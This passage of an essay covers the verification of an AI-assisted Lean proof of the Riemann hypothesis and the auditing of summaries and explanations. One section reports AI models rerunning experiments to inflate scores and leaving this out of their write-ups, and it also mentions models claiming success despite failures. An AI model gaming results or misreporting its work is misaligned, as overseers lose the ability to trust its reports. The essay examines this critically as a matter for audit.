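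Alpöge did not claim he could defend every step. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes him admitting that he was presenting a complete argument before he had mastered much of the mathematics around it. One gap was the theory of higher-rank automorphic forms, a broad family of symmetric functions, according to IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports another footnote, in which he said that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out and that his account of them, which came from a machine-written summary, "might make zero sense". He said that the Lean code should settle any doubt.

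On the first day, anyone with a suitable computer could use the code to test whether the theorem held. But Lean does not compare a proof with an English sentence about theta lifts, so every check would still have passed if Claude's summary had misdescribed the chain. Number theorists could learn from the note which known ideas the proof was supposed to use, but its four pages gave them little help in finding those ideas among 175,187 files.

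### A day of checks

The Oxford mathematician James Maynard said on the day of the announcement that he was 98 or 99 percent certain the proof was correct. He warned that people still had to make sure the statement being proved in Lean was the one they wanted. Hindustan Times expected the review to take weeks, but the main part took about a day.

The statement was easier to check than the moonshine theorem because nobody had to write a new definition. Mathlib already contained one, named `RiemannHypothesis`. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the project that produced it. Under this definition, the hypothesis is that whenever ζ(*s*) = 0, and *s* is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, the real part of *s* is ½. The definition excludes 1 because of how Lean handles functions. The zeta function is infinite at 1, but Lean requires every function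 to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns ζ(1) a meaningless value.

Alpöge could not have adjusted this definition to suit his proof, since it had been public for more than a year. The people who wrote it had also tested the theory around it by using the same family of functions to prove Dirichlet's theorem, which implies, for example, that the sequence 3, 7, 11, 15, … contains infinitely many primes. That proof would probably have failed if the definition had been faulty.

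Two independent comparison tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched Mathlib's definition exactly, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of MIT, who published a log of his checks, also examined whether the theorem would yield other statements equivalent to the hypothesis. This is a useful test of a definition because a subtly wrong one is unlikely to have all the right consequences.

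The proof itself could have failed in several ways. TASR's *Experti potvrdili dôkaz Riemannovej hypotézy matematika L. Alpögeho* reports that dozens of people independently compiled the library and obtained the same proof file, so a fault in one person's computer is unlikely to explain its success. Alpöge or Claude might have slipped the hypothesis in as an assumption, but Sutherland found that the five main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. The files might also have contained malicious code, since Lean source can run programs during compilation. The checkers therefore worked on an export, a plain list of definitions and proofs with no executable code.

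HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) reports results from Sutherland's log. The Rust checker nanoda accepted the proof in 27 minutes and 42 seconds, and another checker, con-leche, took 3 minutes and 15 seconds. Lean4Lean accepted all 175,187 modules, five of them only after Sutherland raised a limit on computing steps. In a separate check by Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo, nanoda accepted 1,484,729 declarations, according to TecnoAndroid's *Ipotesi di Riemann, la dimostrazione con Claude passa i test Lean*. *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) reports that some of Sutherland's extra checks were still running on 22 November, including another pass over the full export by Lean's own kernel.

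By then the Lean and Mathlib communities had already issued a joint declaration, on 21 November, expressing "full confidence" that the statement of the hypothesis and its proof were correct. The non-profit that develops Lean endorsed the declaration, as did the Mathlib Initiative, which supports the library.

Understanding AI concluded that the proof could be wrong only if all the checkers had unnoticed bugs. Ramana Kumar's July exploit, which fooled two kernels with a single proof, shows that such a failure is possible when an author looks for bugs. It is much harder to imagine with this proof. Mint reports that the developers of con-leche and another checker, con-ron, have formal proofs that their programs cannot accept an incorrect proof. Those formal proofs need checking too, but an error would now have to get past both them and several unrelated programs.

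After 21 November, mathematicians could treat results that had assumed the Riemann hypothesis as proven, along with many that had assumed a generalized version for Dirichlet *L*-functions. These relatives of the zeta function track the primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, and so on. Alpöge's theorems cover all Dirichlet *L*-functions, but not the wider families to which number theorists hope to extend the hypothesis.

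One such result is a test for prime numbers that Gary Miller devised in 1976. Eric Bach later showed that, if the generalized hypothesis holds, the test needs at most about 106,000 trial values to decide whether a 100-digit number is prime. A programmer can now rely on that limit without understanding the proof. The practical gain is small because other rigorous tests already existed, but the example shows that a certificate can be useful without an explanation.

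Official recognition will take longer. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a $1 million prize for the problem, still listed it as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

### From 17.4 million lines to 76,000

The certified proof is too long for almost anyone to read. At ten seconds a line, reading it would take about 24 years of full-time work.

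On 25 November, Luke Sernau of Anthropic, working with colleagues and Claude, released a rewritten proof of about 76,000 lines, 99.6% shorter than the original. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reports that it keeps the original's five main theorems and has passed independent checks of its own. At ten seconds a line, it would take about five weeks to read. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture is more than six times as long, at half a million lines.

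The team also released a version of about 300,000 lines for people to read. Some reports give larger figures, 113,000 lines for the compact version and 477,000 for the readable one, because they count comments and blank lines. HeadTopics' *Riemann hypothesis* explains this for the compact version. On either count, the readable version is about four times as long as the compact one. The shortest proof is rarely the easiest to follow, because a kernel does not need the intermediate statements and spelled-out steps that help a person.

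According to HeadTopics, Sernau's team did more than clean up the code, which may be why the proof shrank so much. If an argument goes through a hundred cases one by one, a program that only deletes unused material has to keep them all, while an author who understands the argument, or a model that can search for a different one, may find a single lemma that covers all hundred.

This kind of shortening is much safer than summarizing. Claude may well have made mistakes during the rewrite, but a kernel would have rejected them, and a comparison tool can confirm that the five theorems have not changed. Neither check shows that the short proof uses the same argument as the long one. Someone who studies the 76,000 lines will learn a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but parts of it may differ from the proof that Alpöge's note describes.

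Even so, after the rewrite, a small group of specialists could plan to read the whole formal proof, or divide it among themselves, and expect to finish within months.

### Accounts in prose

Rubinstein wrote the first outside account of the mathematics and had a draft online by 22 November. He has also written a guide for readers and an analysis that sets out the core of the argument in 15 steps. According to Root.cz, the analysis connects the primes with elliptic curves, complex multiplication and theta functions.

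These are all established subjects, but specialists are surprised by how the proof combines them. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions of an equation such as *y*² = *x*³ − *x*. This curve has complex multiplication, meaning it has extra symmetries. For example, replacing *x* with −*x* and *y* with *iy*, where *i* is the square root of −1, turns any solution into another. Theta functions are infinite sums built from squares, such as 1 + 2*q* + 2*q*⁴ + 2*q*⁹ + …, and Riemann used one in his 1859 paper.

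A central idea in Rubinstein's analysis is a conflict between divisibility and size. For example, a whole number divisible by 2²⁰ must be zero or have a size of at least 1,048,576, so if a separate argument shows that its size is less than a million, it must be zero. The proof constructs far more elaborate objects that are also highly divisible and limited in size, and the conflict between these properties leads to estimates with the exponent ½.

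Divisibility by a high power of a prime is the whole-number counterpart of a repeated zero, since a polynomial with a zero repeated five times at 3 is divisible by (*x* − 3)⁵. Rubinstein's account therefore fits the comparison with Stepanov in Alpöge's note. This is some evidence that the note was faithful in outline, despite its author's doubts, but Rubinstein could have read the note before writing his own account.

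The 15-step outline let mathematicians start to ask questions that had been hard to ask from the code, such as where the exponent ½ comes from or which step would fail for a different kind of *L*-function. They could not yet verify each step from the outline alone, because it left out most of the argument.

Two long texts are meant to explain the proof to human readers. The rh-lean-roadmap project has published an exposition of 1,687 pages, and the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki has prepared one of 1,155 pages. Root.cz reports that both let a reader follow the argument step by step and connect it with the formal proof. AI did a substantial share of the writing, and no one has yet completed an independent human review of either text.

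The link to the code lets a reader who doubts a lemma look up its formal version and see exactly what Lean has confirmed. But a paragraph can still misdescribe a correct lemma, or give a reason for it that the code does not use. Lean's kernel checks only the code, so the reader has to check the paragraph against it.

Abhishek Saha of Queen Mary University of London had estimated that mathematicians working together could bring the proof below 10,000 readable pages, and perhaps below 1,000. The AI-assisted texts came close to 1,000 pages within about ten days of the release. Review has not sped up similarly. A person who reads ten pages of difficult mathematics a day would need almost four months to read Naskręcki's version.

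Readers may eventually have a different proof of the theorem. On the same day as Alpöge, Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, released an incomplete proof he had worked on for almost 12 years without AI. Brian Conrad of Stanford, who supervised his doctorate, called it credible, without major gaps, and completely different in approach. Masullo described the 940-page manuscript as unfit for submission. If it holds up, he will be able to answer questions about why it works, but his proof will not explain the argument that Alpöge and Claude found.

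On 29 November Axiom announced that it had extended their argument to the Dedekind zeta functions of two families of number fields, the totally real fields and the CM fields. A number field is a number system that contains the ordinary fractions, and its Dedekind zeta function plays the role that Riemann's plays for whole numbers. The extension adds nothing for the system of numbers *a* + *b*√2, where *a* and *b* are fractions, because its zeta function is the product of Riemann's and a Dirichlet *L*-function. The zeta function of the system generated by a root of *x*³ − 4*x* + 1 has no such factorization, so the extension does add something there.

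The extension is a step towards the Extended Riemann Hypothesis, which Alpöge had expected to follow "with more time". It also suggests that others could use the method only nine days after its release. But Axiom is an AI company, so the result may reflect what its software can do with the method more than what its mathematicians understand.

The certificate for the extension is weaker than the one for the original. An independent check on 30 November confirmed that the code compiles and relies on exactly three external axioms, all of which Axiom had disclosed. Each stands for a published theorem. Specialists still have to confirm that the axioms match those theorems, because an axiom that claims more than its theorem would leave a gap that Lean cannot detect.

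## What summaries keep and lose, and how to audit them

Few people who rely on the Riemann hypothesis will read 76,000 lines of Lean or 1,155 pages of exposition. Most will read a summary, and no kernel checks a summary against the work behind it. A summary is lossy compression. It leaves things out, and nobody can rebuild the original from it. Whether that matters depends on what the reader wants to know.

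### What compression can preserve

Information theory sets a limit on what any summary can keep. Its basic quantity, the mutual information *I*(*X*; *Y*), measures how much learning *Y* reduces uncertainty about *X*, on average. The unit is the bit, the amount that settles a yes/no question with even odds. Let *Q* be the answer to a reader's question, *D* a derivation, and *S* a summary that depends on nothing but *D*. The data processing inequality is

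*I*(*Q*; *S*) ≤ *I*(*Q*; *D*).

In words, a summary cannot contain more information about the answer than the derivation does. The two sides are equal only if *D* adds nothing about *Q* for someone who already knows *S*.

Suppose researchers test a drug on younger and older patients. Before the test, the drug is equally likely to help or not help each group, independently of the other. The full report gives the result for each group, while a one-line summary gives only whether the drug helped at least one of them. The summary is enough for a reader who wants to know only that. But a doctor with an 80-year-old patient needs to know whether the drug helps older patients, and on that question the report provides one bit of information and the summary only about 0.31 bits on average. If the summary is positive, the chance that the drug helps older patients rises from a half to two thirds, which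 leaves the doctor almost as unsure as before.

The same sentence can be adequate for one reader and poor for another, so nobody can call a summary adequate without naming the questions it has to answer. The writer has to guess those questions, so a model summarizing its own work has to predict what people would ask if they had seen everything it did.

The inequality is about how much information a text contains, however hard that information is to extract. Rubinstein's 15-step outline of the Riemann proof contains far less information than the original 17.4 million lines, but a mathematician will learn more from an hour with the outline than from an hour with the original. The inequality also applies only if the writer used nothing but the derivation. A language model may draw on its training, so its summary may contain a correct fact that the source lacks, or an invention, and the reader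 usually cannot tell which.

### Three ways to fail

A summary can contain claims that the source does not support, omit something that matters, or misstate how certain or how general a finding is. All three occur in notes of medical consultations, which *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) examines. Many doctors now use AI scribes, programs that listen to a consultation and draft the note. Two of three commercial scribes recorded physical examinations for consultations held by telephone. Of 565 notes from the three products, 31.3% had at least one confirmed failure, and the largest group of failures involved missing or incorrect allergies and medication.

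The clearest example of misstated confidence comes from clinician-written notes in two public collections, where "i think you've got a little contusion" became a definite diagnosis. All 98 clinician notes the team audited differed from the transcript in at least one material way, and in the larger collection 56% of the discrepancies were missing facts. This standard is stricter than medical practice, since a good note leaves a lot out, but the results do mean that human summaries are a poor reference for judging AI ones.

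The categories overlap. A summary that drops the words "among adults with obesity" both omits a detail and widens the claim. The distinction still helps in choosing a remedy. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) classifies mistakes in AI answers about research papers, and it allows an answer to be both incorrect and incomplete. It recommends checking citations, numbers and equations for incorrect answers. For incomplete ones, it recommends using prompts that ask for more detail and listing the items an answer must contain.

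### From 31 million tokens to 35 pages

In August 2026, three months before Alpöge's announcement, an unreleased version of Claude proved a weaker result about the zeta function. Mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6% of the zeros that matter for the primes are on the line where all of them would lie if the Riemann hypothesis is true. Anthropic reported that Claude had raised this lower bound to 67.2%. The November proof has overtaken that result, but the record of how Claude found it is unusually full, so we can compare the paper with the work behind it.

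Jarred Sumner, a member of staff who is not a mathematician, had asked Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis itself. Claude tried 650 ideas in a first session, and none worked. In a second session, which took a day and a half, it coordinated about 60 subagents, copies of itself that worked on parts of the problem. They ran 2,400 shell commands and wrote hundreds of Python scripts. The two sessions produced 31 million tokens of output. The resulting paper, *More Than Two Thirds of the Zeros of the Riemann Zeta Function* (2026), has 35 pages. If a page of dense mathematics is roughly 1,500 tokens, the paper contains about one token for every 600 that Claude produced.

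The argument can be shortened much further. It puts *N* zeros into a large matrix (a square table of numbers). Known estimates for sums over the primes fix two totals for this matrix, about *N* and (4/3)*N*. Pairs of zeros off the line would affect the matrix differently from zeros on it, and an inequality then shows that at least 4*N* − 2*N* − (4/3)*N* = (2/3)*N* of the zeros are on the line.

The body of the paper presents the finished argument in logical order and leaves out nearly all of the search. A short appendix describes some of the search. At one stage, 23 agents pursued separate approaches. Most explained precisely why their approach failed, and a few found small new facts, which the appendix mentions without proofs. The successful approach began with an agent that was trying to find an upper bound on a different quantity. The bound gave no information, but the agent noticed that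 counting the opposite way seemed to put half the zeros on the line. A later agent raised the proportion to two thirds.

These omissions are harmless for a mathematician who wants to know whether the theorem is true, because 650 earlier failures do not make a proof any less valid. The paper also states that its results have no bearing on the Riemann hypothesis in either direction, that its method cannot reach the remaining third of the zeros, and that a symbolic check of the constants did not cover the error bounds. A Lean proof accompanies the main theorems, but a commentary titled *Anthropic Searched the Riemann Hypothesis Using 31M Output Tokens* points out that the Lean proof's headline statements leave out the paper's explicit error term.

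The headline "from 41.6% to 67.2%" leaves out earlier results that reached two thirds under extra assumptions, so the number sounds new. In 1973, Hugh Montgomery showed that at least two thirds of the zeros are simple, meaning not repeated, if the Riemann hypothesis is true. Daniel Goldston and Ade Irma Suriajaya later showed that two thirds of the zeros are on the line if all of them are at least very close to it. Claude then removed that last assumption. The paper explains this history at length, but most people who saw the two percentages will not have read it.

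Claude is the paper's only named author. A note on the first page credits Claude with the argument and its verification, and says that Ralph Furman and Levent Alpöge "take responsibility for its communication". They had studied the result, checked the argument and placed it among earlier work. Readers can therefore hold two people to account for a misleading sentence, which they couldn't do if only a model were named. But the acknowledgments assign any remaining errors to the author, Claude, so responsibility isn't fully separated. Both men also work for Anthropic. Two outside experts, Goldston and Brian Conrey, read the paper on short notice. Anthropic also published transcripts of the search, so readers can look for what the paper omits.

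Those transcripts matter most to people with a different question, such as how often a model succeeds on famous problems, because the 650 failures are most of the evidence for answering it. *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism* (2026) argues that nobody can evaluate claims of improved efficiency without seeing every attempt, and that reports of AI discoveries generally don't include even a transcript.

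### When failed attempts change the finding

In experimental work, leaving out failed runs can make the finding false. Suppose a useless method has a 5% chance of looking like an improvement in any one run. After 20 runs, the chance that at least one looks good is 64%. A write-up of only the best run could be accurate in every sentence and still lead readers to a false conclusion.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which something close to this happened. The group asked two models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, to invent a technique for the later stages of training a language model. Each had 3,000 hours of graphics processor time and no internet access. Epoch compared their results with those of a technique that human researchers had recently published and neither model had seen. Sol's technique achieved 15%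 of the human technique's gain, after an adjustment for slower training, and Fable 5's brought no improvement.

The write-ups gave a better impression. Both models had rerun nearly identical training runs, which gave a method more chances to score well by luck, and the transcripts show that both recognized this would falsely inflate their scores. In its transcript, Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned them only in passing and for only some of the measures, and Sol's did not mention them at all. Both write-ups also described the models' mechanisms in detail without making clear that these did little or already existed. Owen and Bye judge that the write-ups "weren't directly untrue".

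The experiment covered one task and two models, so it cannot show how common the behaviour is. But other experiments have found similar problems. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026), an account of four attempts at autonomous research, describes models that consistently reported success despite clear failures. The paper suggests that training on human approval rewards optimistic framing.

Models can also include too many caveats. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* covers an experiment in which agents spent up to six days on questions from two unpublished papers. The papers' own authors reviewed the results and rejected both. One reviewer, David Africa, called the prose "dense and heavily hedged" and said it often obscured what the agent had done and found. If every claim carries a caveat, the caveats no longer help readers pick out the weak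 claims.

### Claims that grow wider

*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) is the largest study of how summaries change the scope of findings. Peters and Chin-Yee compared 4,900 summaries from ten models with the original texts, 200 abstracts and 100 full medical articles from leading journals. They looked for three changes: dropping a quantity so that a claim covers a whole category, moving a result from the past tense to the present, and turning a description into a recommendation.

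One trial concluded that a weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 mg of dulaglutide improved blood sugar control more than a placebo did over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. In a summary generated by Meta's LLaMA 3.3, this became "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. The summary kept the drug, the disease and the patient group, but it left out the dose, the placebo comparison and the time limit, and added a safety claim that wasn't in the trial's conclusion.

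Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a conclusion that was broad in one of the three senses. When the researchers simply asked for a summary, the number rose to 65 for ChatGPT-4o and 89 for LLaMA 3.3. Summaries by Claude models did not differ significantly from the original abstracts. Telling the models to avoid inaccuracies raised the count for most of them. DeepSeek's went from 46 to 87, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 31 to 24.

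Peters and Chin-Yee also compared three of the models with experts who had summarized the same 100 medical articles for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The odds that a summary contained a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high for the models, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.06 to 7.70. An odds ratio overstates the difference in percentages. If 30% of the experts' summaries had contained such a conclusion, the models' share would be about 68%.

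The study's measure is strict. It counts a change from "was associated" to "is associated" as an overgeneralization, which many readers would find harmless. The study also tests only whether summaries match their sources, not whether the broader claims are true. Its newest models date from early 2025, so its percentages do not describe the models of late 2026. But most of the newer models in the study overgeneralized more than the older ones, which is a reason to doubt that the problem will go away by itself.

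Readers can misunderstand a summary even when it repeats a scientist's exact words. "Statins reduce cardiovascular events" could refer to most patients or to a few, and *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli et al., 2025) found that laypeople, scientists and language models interpret such sentences differently.

Two newer studies found different main failures. In *Faithful by Design* (2026), an annotator scored AI summaries of clinical trials from 1 to 3 on six aspects of faithfulness. The summaries scored lowest on unsupported claims, averaging 1.55, and next lowest on factual accuracy, at 2.29. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) found no inventions or distortions by GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro in 75 question instances about research on microbes and cancer. The models still left things out, and on questions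 of method they often failed to consider sample size, the country of the study or possible errors in the papers.

The tasks may explain much of the difference, because a specific question about a paper leaves a model less room to invent than a request to retell a trial for patients. The first study also relied on a single annotator and 51 examples. If better models invent less, omissions will make up a growing share of the remaining errors.

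### Summaries of summaries

Work that is too long for one reader often reaches people through several layers of summary. OpenAI studied this early on with novels, in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021). The study used GPT-3, which could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time. A program cut each book into chunks, and the model summarized every chunk. It then summarized groups of those summaries, typically 10 to 13 at a time, until one summary was left.

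The aim was to train a model on a task that people could not easily judge. To rate one step, a person needed to read only the short text that went into it. Collecting the same data from people who had read whole books would have cost more than 50 times as much. The summaries were plausible but uneven. About 5% of the books got one as good as a human's, but many summaries left out important details or missed the broader context. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* introduces a woman named Laura, who has breast cancer, without explaining why she is there.

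A fact lost from a low-level summary cannot return higher up, because each layer is written only from the one beneath it. The data processing inequality applies at every step, so the losses accumulate. If each of four layers kept a given important fact 90% of the time, it would reach the top 66% of the time. Invented details can also be passed up, because a false detail in a low-level summary becomes part of the source for the next one. A person who compares the two summaries will then find that they agree.

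Wu and colleagues also reported that the model's inputs at the higher levels of the tree, which were summaries written by models, drifted away from the texts it had trained on. The drift was worse further up. They did not measure it systematically, but found that more training at the bottom level generally led to better-rated summaries one level up.

Later models can read far more at once, but teams of agents have brought back layers of summary. In the zeta search, an agent's report went to the coordinating model, which reported to Sumner. When an agent claimed that half the zeros were on the line, the coordinating model told Sumner that the agent had produced an argument with this conclusion, and that it would bet on the argument failing in at least two places. The argument survived review, so the doubts were misplaced, but Sumner had learned how uncertain the claim was at the time. The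 shorter summary "An agent has proved one half" would have omitted that uncertainty.

### Tracing each claim

The most direct audit is to split a summary into single claims and look up the source of each one. In the tree of book summaries, a reader can trace an isolated fact down through the layers to the original page. This works less well for a claim about a whole book, such as that its hero slowly loses faith in politics, because no single passage supports it. The zeta paper has a table that matches its main lemmas to named theorems in the Lean code.

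The auditor has to check that a source supports the claim as strongly as it is worded, not just that it covers the same subject. The dulaglutide trial, for example, does not support "effective and safe" without the dose and the 26 weeks. The source also has to be the original record. Someone who traced the claims in Sol's write-up to its best scores would have found that the numbers matched but missed the reruns, which were visible only in the fuller record of the work.

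### Finding what is missing

Tracing starts from the claims in the summary, so it cannot find omissions. An auditor can look for these by putting the same questions to people who have read the source and people who have read only the summary. The questions should be written by somebody who has not seen the summary, because anyone who has will tend to ask about what it covers. A third group should read neither text, to show how many questions people can answer from general knowledge. Suppose the source readers score 90%, the summary readers 60% and the third group 40%. Reading the source raised scores by 50 points and reading the summary raised them by 20, so the summary conveyed 40% of what people learned from the source, as measured by these questions.

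Wu and colleagues ran one part of this test with a model as the reader. It answered questions about books and film scripts from the summaries alone, and its results were competitive with those of other systems. For a derivation that no person can read, a model would also have to write the questions or take the place of the readers of the source. But models have been much worse at noticing what is missing than what has been added. *AbsenceBench* (Fox and colleagues, 2025) gave models an original document and an edited version side by side. The models found inserted text with accuracy scores of 86% to 99.5%, but their scores fell by an average of 56.9% when text had been removed instead.

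Fox and colleagues, whose lead author works at an AI evaluation company, tested whether AI judges could do better on medical notes. They built 500 pairs of notes that differed by a single error. The flawed note omitted a fact from the consultation in most pairs and added or altered one in the rest. They measured how often a judge scored the flawed note below the correct one, where chance is 0.5. Eight judge designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on additions and alterations, but only 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions. Rewording the instructions or letting several judges vote did not make them detect omissions well enough to be usable. In a separate study that they cite, physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors, so this weakness may be specific to AI judges.

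Their explanation is that "is anything missing?" doesn't direct a model to any particular text to check. They had more success when the judge first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked the note for each one. Doing this in separate steps flagged 24.6% of the notes with omissions and raised false alarms on 2.7% of sound notes. Doing it all in one step was cheaper to run and flagged 36.9%, with 6.2% false alarms. Both versions still missed most of the omissions, and both also failed when the missing fact appeared under another heading in the note.

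A list of facts is of limited use if nobody agrees which ones matter. When two leading models graded the same details by importance, their agreement scored 0.18, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When Fox's team gave two models written criteria, the score was 0.66. The problem of adequacy recurs here, because someone has to choose the criteria, which stand in for the questions a reader would ask.

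*OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) learns from old summaries which sentences in a patient's record clinicians tended to include, so nobody has to write such criteria by hand. It then flags similar sentences that an AI summary has left out. This takes under 20 seconds and costs 3 to 13 cents per summary. The system would presumably miss the same things those clinicians overlooked, and for a new kind of AI finding there are no past human summaries to learn from.

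*COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) offers a test for auditors who already have a particular fact in mind. It changes that one fact in the source, keeps the summary as it is, and measures how much the change lowers the probability a language model assigns to the summary. For example, if the source gives a dose of 5 mg, changing it to 50 mg should lower the probability a lot when the summary repeats the original dose, but make little difference when the summary never mentions it.

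### How many claims to check

A long report may contain thousands of claims, and an auditor can usually check only some of them. If 5% of the claims are bad, 59 random checks have just over a 95% chance of finding at least one, because the chance that all 59 miss is 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.9%. Fifty-nine checks are enough whether the report contains 2,000 claims or two million, which makes sampling attractive for auditing the output of a fast system.

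This holds only if the checks are reliable. Suppose the checker recognizes a bad claim 37% of the time, about the rate at which Fox's better method flagged notes with omissions. The chance of catching at least one bad claim in 59 checks then drops from 95% to about 67%. The auditor should also draw the sample after the report is final. A system that knew in advance which 59 claims the auditor would check could cheat, like a prover who knows the verifier's challenges.

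Sampling can estimate how common errors are, but it will usually miss a rare error that matters. Suppose a report makes 1,000 claims and its conclusion depends on one of them, which is false. A random sample of 59 claims has about a 6% chance (59 in 1,000) of including it. To raise that chance to 95%, the auditor would have to check 950 claims. Finding no errors in the sample of 59 would be reasonable evidence that fewer than 5% of the claims are wrong, but almost no evidence that the conclusion is right.

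It makes more sense to identify the claims the conclusion depends on, check all of those, and sample the rest. Mathematicians reviewing the zeta paper could do this because a proof shows which steps depend on which. An ordinary report may not show these dependencies, and it may omit the decisive fact. In Epoch's test, that fact was the number of reruns. Sol's write-up never mentioned the number, so checking every claim in the write-up would not have revealed it.

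## Explanations and how to tell whether people have understood them

A summary can pass every audit and still leave its readers able only to repeat the finding. *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?* (Shalyt, Regev et al., 2026) notes that ancient astronomers predicted eclipses accurately from cycles in past observations without understanding gravity or orbits. A list of eclipse dates compiled this way can be true and faithful to the observations, but someone who has only the list cannot work out how the dates would change if the Moon's orbit were wider, or whether Jupiter's moons should cause eclipses too. Someone who has learned Newton's theory of gravity can work out both.

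An explanation need not contain more information than a summary of the same length, but it must include the parts from which a reader can work out the rest. Shalyt and colleagues worry that AI is moving physics back towards prediction without explanation, since systems such as Google DeepMind's weather model GraphCast forecast very accurately without providing any physical law. They also concede that some future discoveries may depend on mathematics that AI cannot explain to people, and that waiting until people understand it could then slow science down.

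### Reciting a proof and adapting it

Suppose a student has memorized the usual proof that √2 is not a fraction. It starts from the opposite assumption, that √2 = *a*/*b* in lowest terms. Then *a*² = 2*b*², so *a*² is even, and *a* must be even too, say *a* = 2*c*. Substituting gives *b*² = 2*c*², so *b* is also even, which contradicts the assumption that *a*/*b* was in lowest terms.

The student can write this proof out without a mistake. A teacher then asks whether the argument also works for √3 and √4. It works for √3, with "divisible by 3" in place of "even". It must fail for √4, which equals 2, and it fails at the step from "4 divides *a*²" to "4 divides *a*". When *a* is 6, for example, 4 divides 36 but not 6. A student who simply replaces 2 with 4 throughout will wrongly conclude that 2 is not a fraction, although it equals 2/1.

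On one account, people understand a theorem when they grasp why it is true. The student probably doesn't, but this is hard to show because a student can recite the reason along with everything else. Boston Review lists several recent proposals from philosophers who have tried to be more precise. One is that understanding a proof means reconstructing the plan behind it. The student fails by that standard if they cannot say why the fraction has to be in lowest terms.

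Other philosophers identify understanding with abilities, such as using a result, extending it and seeing where it stops working. On this account, the student's answers to the questions about √3 and √4 show whether the student understands, which makes it the most useful account for designing tests. Its weakness is that people can acquire an ability very narrowly. After thirty exercises on square roots, the student might manage the thirty-first and still be lost when the teacher asks about the cube root of 2. We therefore learn little from a test of ability unless its problems differ from the ones people have practised.

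The mathematician William Thurston was more concerned with the whole field than with single readers. In a 1994 essay he argued that what mathematicians accomplish is to "advance human understanding of mathematics". He had learned this partly from a failure early in his career, when he proved a rapid series of theorems about foliations, which divide a space into layers, and wrote them up so tersely that other people left the subject. By Thurston's standard, the student who recites a proof has not advanced human understanding, although someone who hears the recitation may be able to use it. By the same standard, the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis counts as progress mainly because of the explanations that people have begun to build on it.

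Thurston's standard may be too strict, since the certificate let programmers rely on Miller's prime test immediately. The mathematician David Bessis is less strict, holding that knowing a result is true without understanding it has some value but is not the end point. Thurston's standard also provides no way to measure what an individual reader has learned, so experiments have to test readers' abilities instead.

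### Machines that teach

In 1988 the computer scientist Donald Michie proposed grading learning machines partly by what people can learn from them. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2025) describes his three grades. A weak system gets better at its task as it receives more data. A strong system also expresses what it has learned in symbols that people can read. An ultra-strong system must also help people who study its explanations do measurably better on new cases than people who study the examples alone. For example, a program that learns to find faults in engines is weak, becomes strong if it prints its rules, and is ultra-strong only if mechanics who read those rules find faults better than mechanics who had the same examples without the rules.

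The comparison with self-study is a demanding test because people improve with practice even without an explanation. If both groups start at 50%, and the taught group reaches 75% while the self-study group reaches 70%, the explanation added 5 percentage points, not 25.

Stephen Muggleton, Ute Schmid and colleagues reported the first demonstration in 2018. Their participants could not work out a relation from examples alone, but they could apply the definition a program had learned from those examples.

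Two years later, a follow-up, *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Ai, Muggleton and colleagues, 2020), showed that explanations can also do harm. It used noughts and crosses and a disguised version of the game, in which two players claim territories on three islands and a player wins by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. One rule the program learned for winning in two turns was to choose a move that leaves you with two open pairs and your opponent with none.

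Participants chose moves in 15 positions, trained on nine others, then faced 15 more. During training, one group saw only which move was right, while the other also saw an explanation generated from the program's rules. The explanations helped when the rules were short and easy to carry out. Otherwise, people who had read the explanations did significantly worse than people who had taught themselves. The researchers concluded that a machine's theory has to be simple enough to learn and that applying it has to take less mental effort than solving the problem directly, two conditions that even a true explanation can fail to meet.

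The final positions were rotated and flipped versions of the first 15, so they tested fairly close transfer. The researchers also asked people to describe their strategies and graded the answers. Answers that correctly mentioned a single idea, such as making a pair, got the lowest useful grade, and the highest went to answers that gave the causal reason, for instance that an opponent can block only one of two pairs. This grading would identify a student who has learned the right habit without the reason for it.

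Writing these explanations took experts a lot of work, so in 2025 Ai, Langer and colleagues tried to automate it. Participants had to find the one faulty part in an electrical circuit with as few tests as possible. The best first test splits the possible faults into two equal groups, because either outcome rules out half of them. The same strategy works for finding a blockage in a system of pipes or a number in an ordered list, and the researchers used both as transfer problems. A program learned the strategy, and language models turned it into explanations. Three models then scored the explanations, including two that had helped to write some of them.

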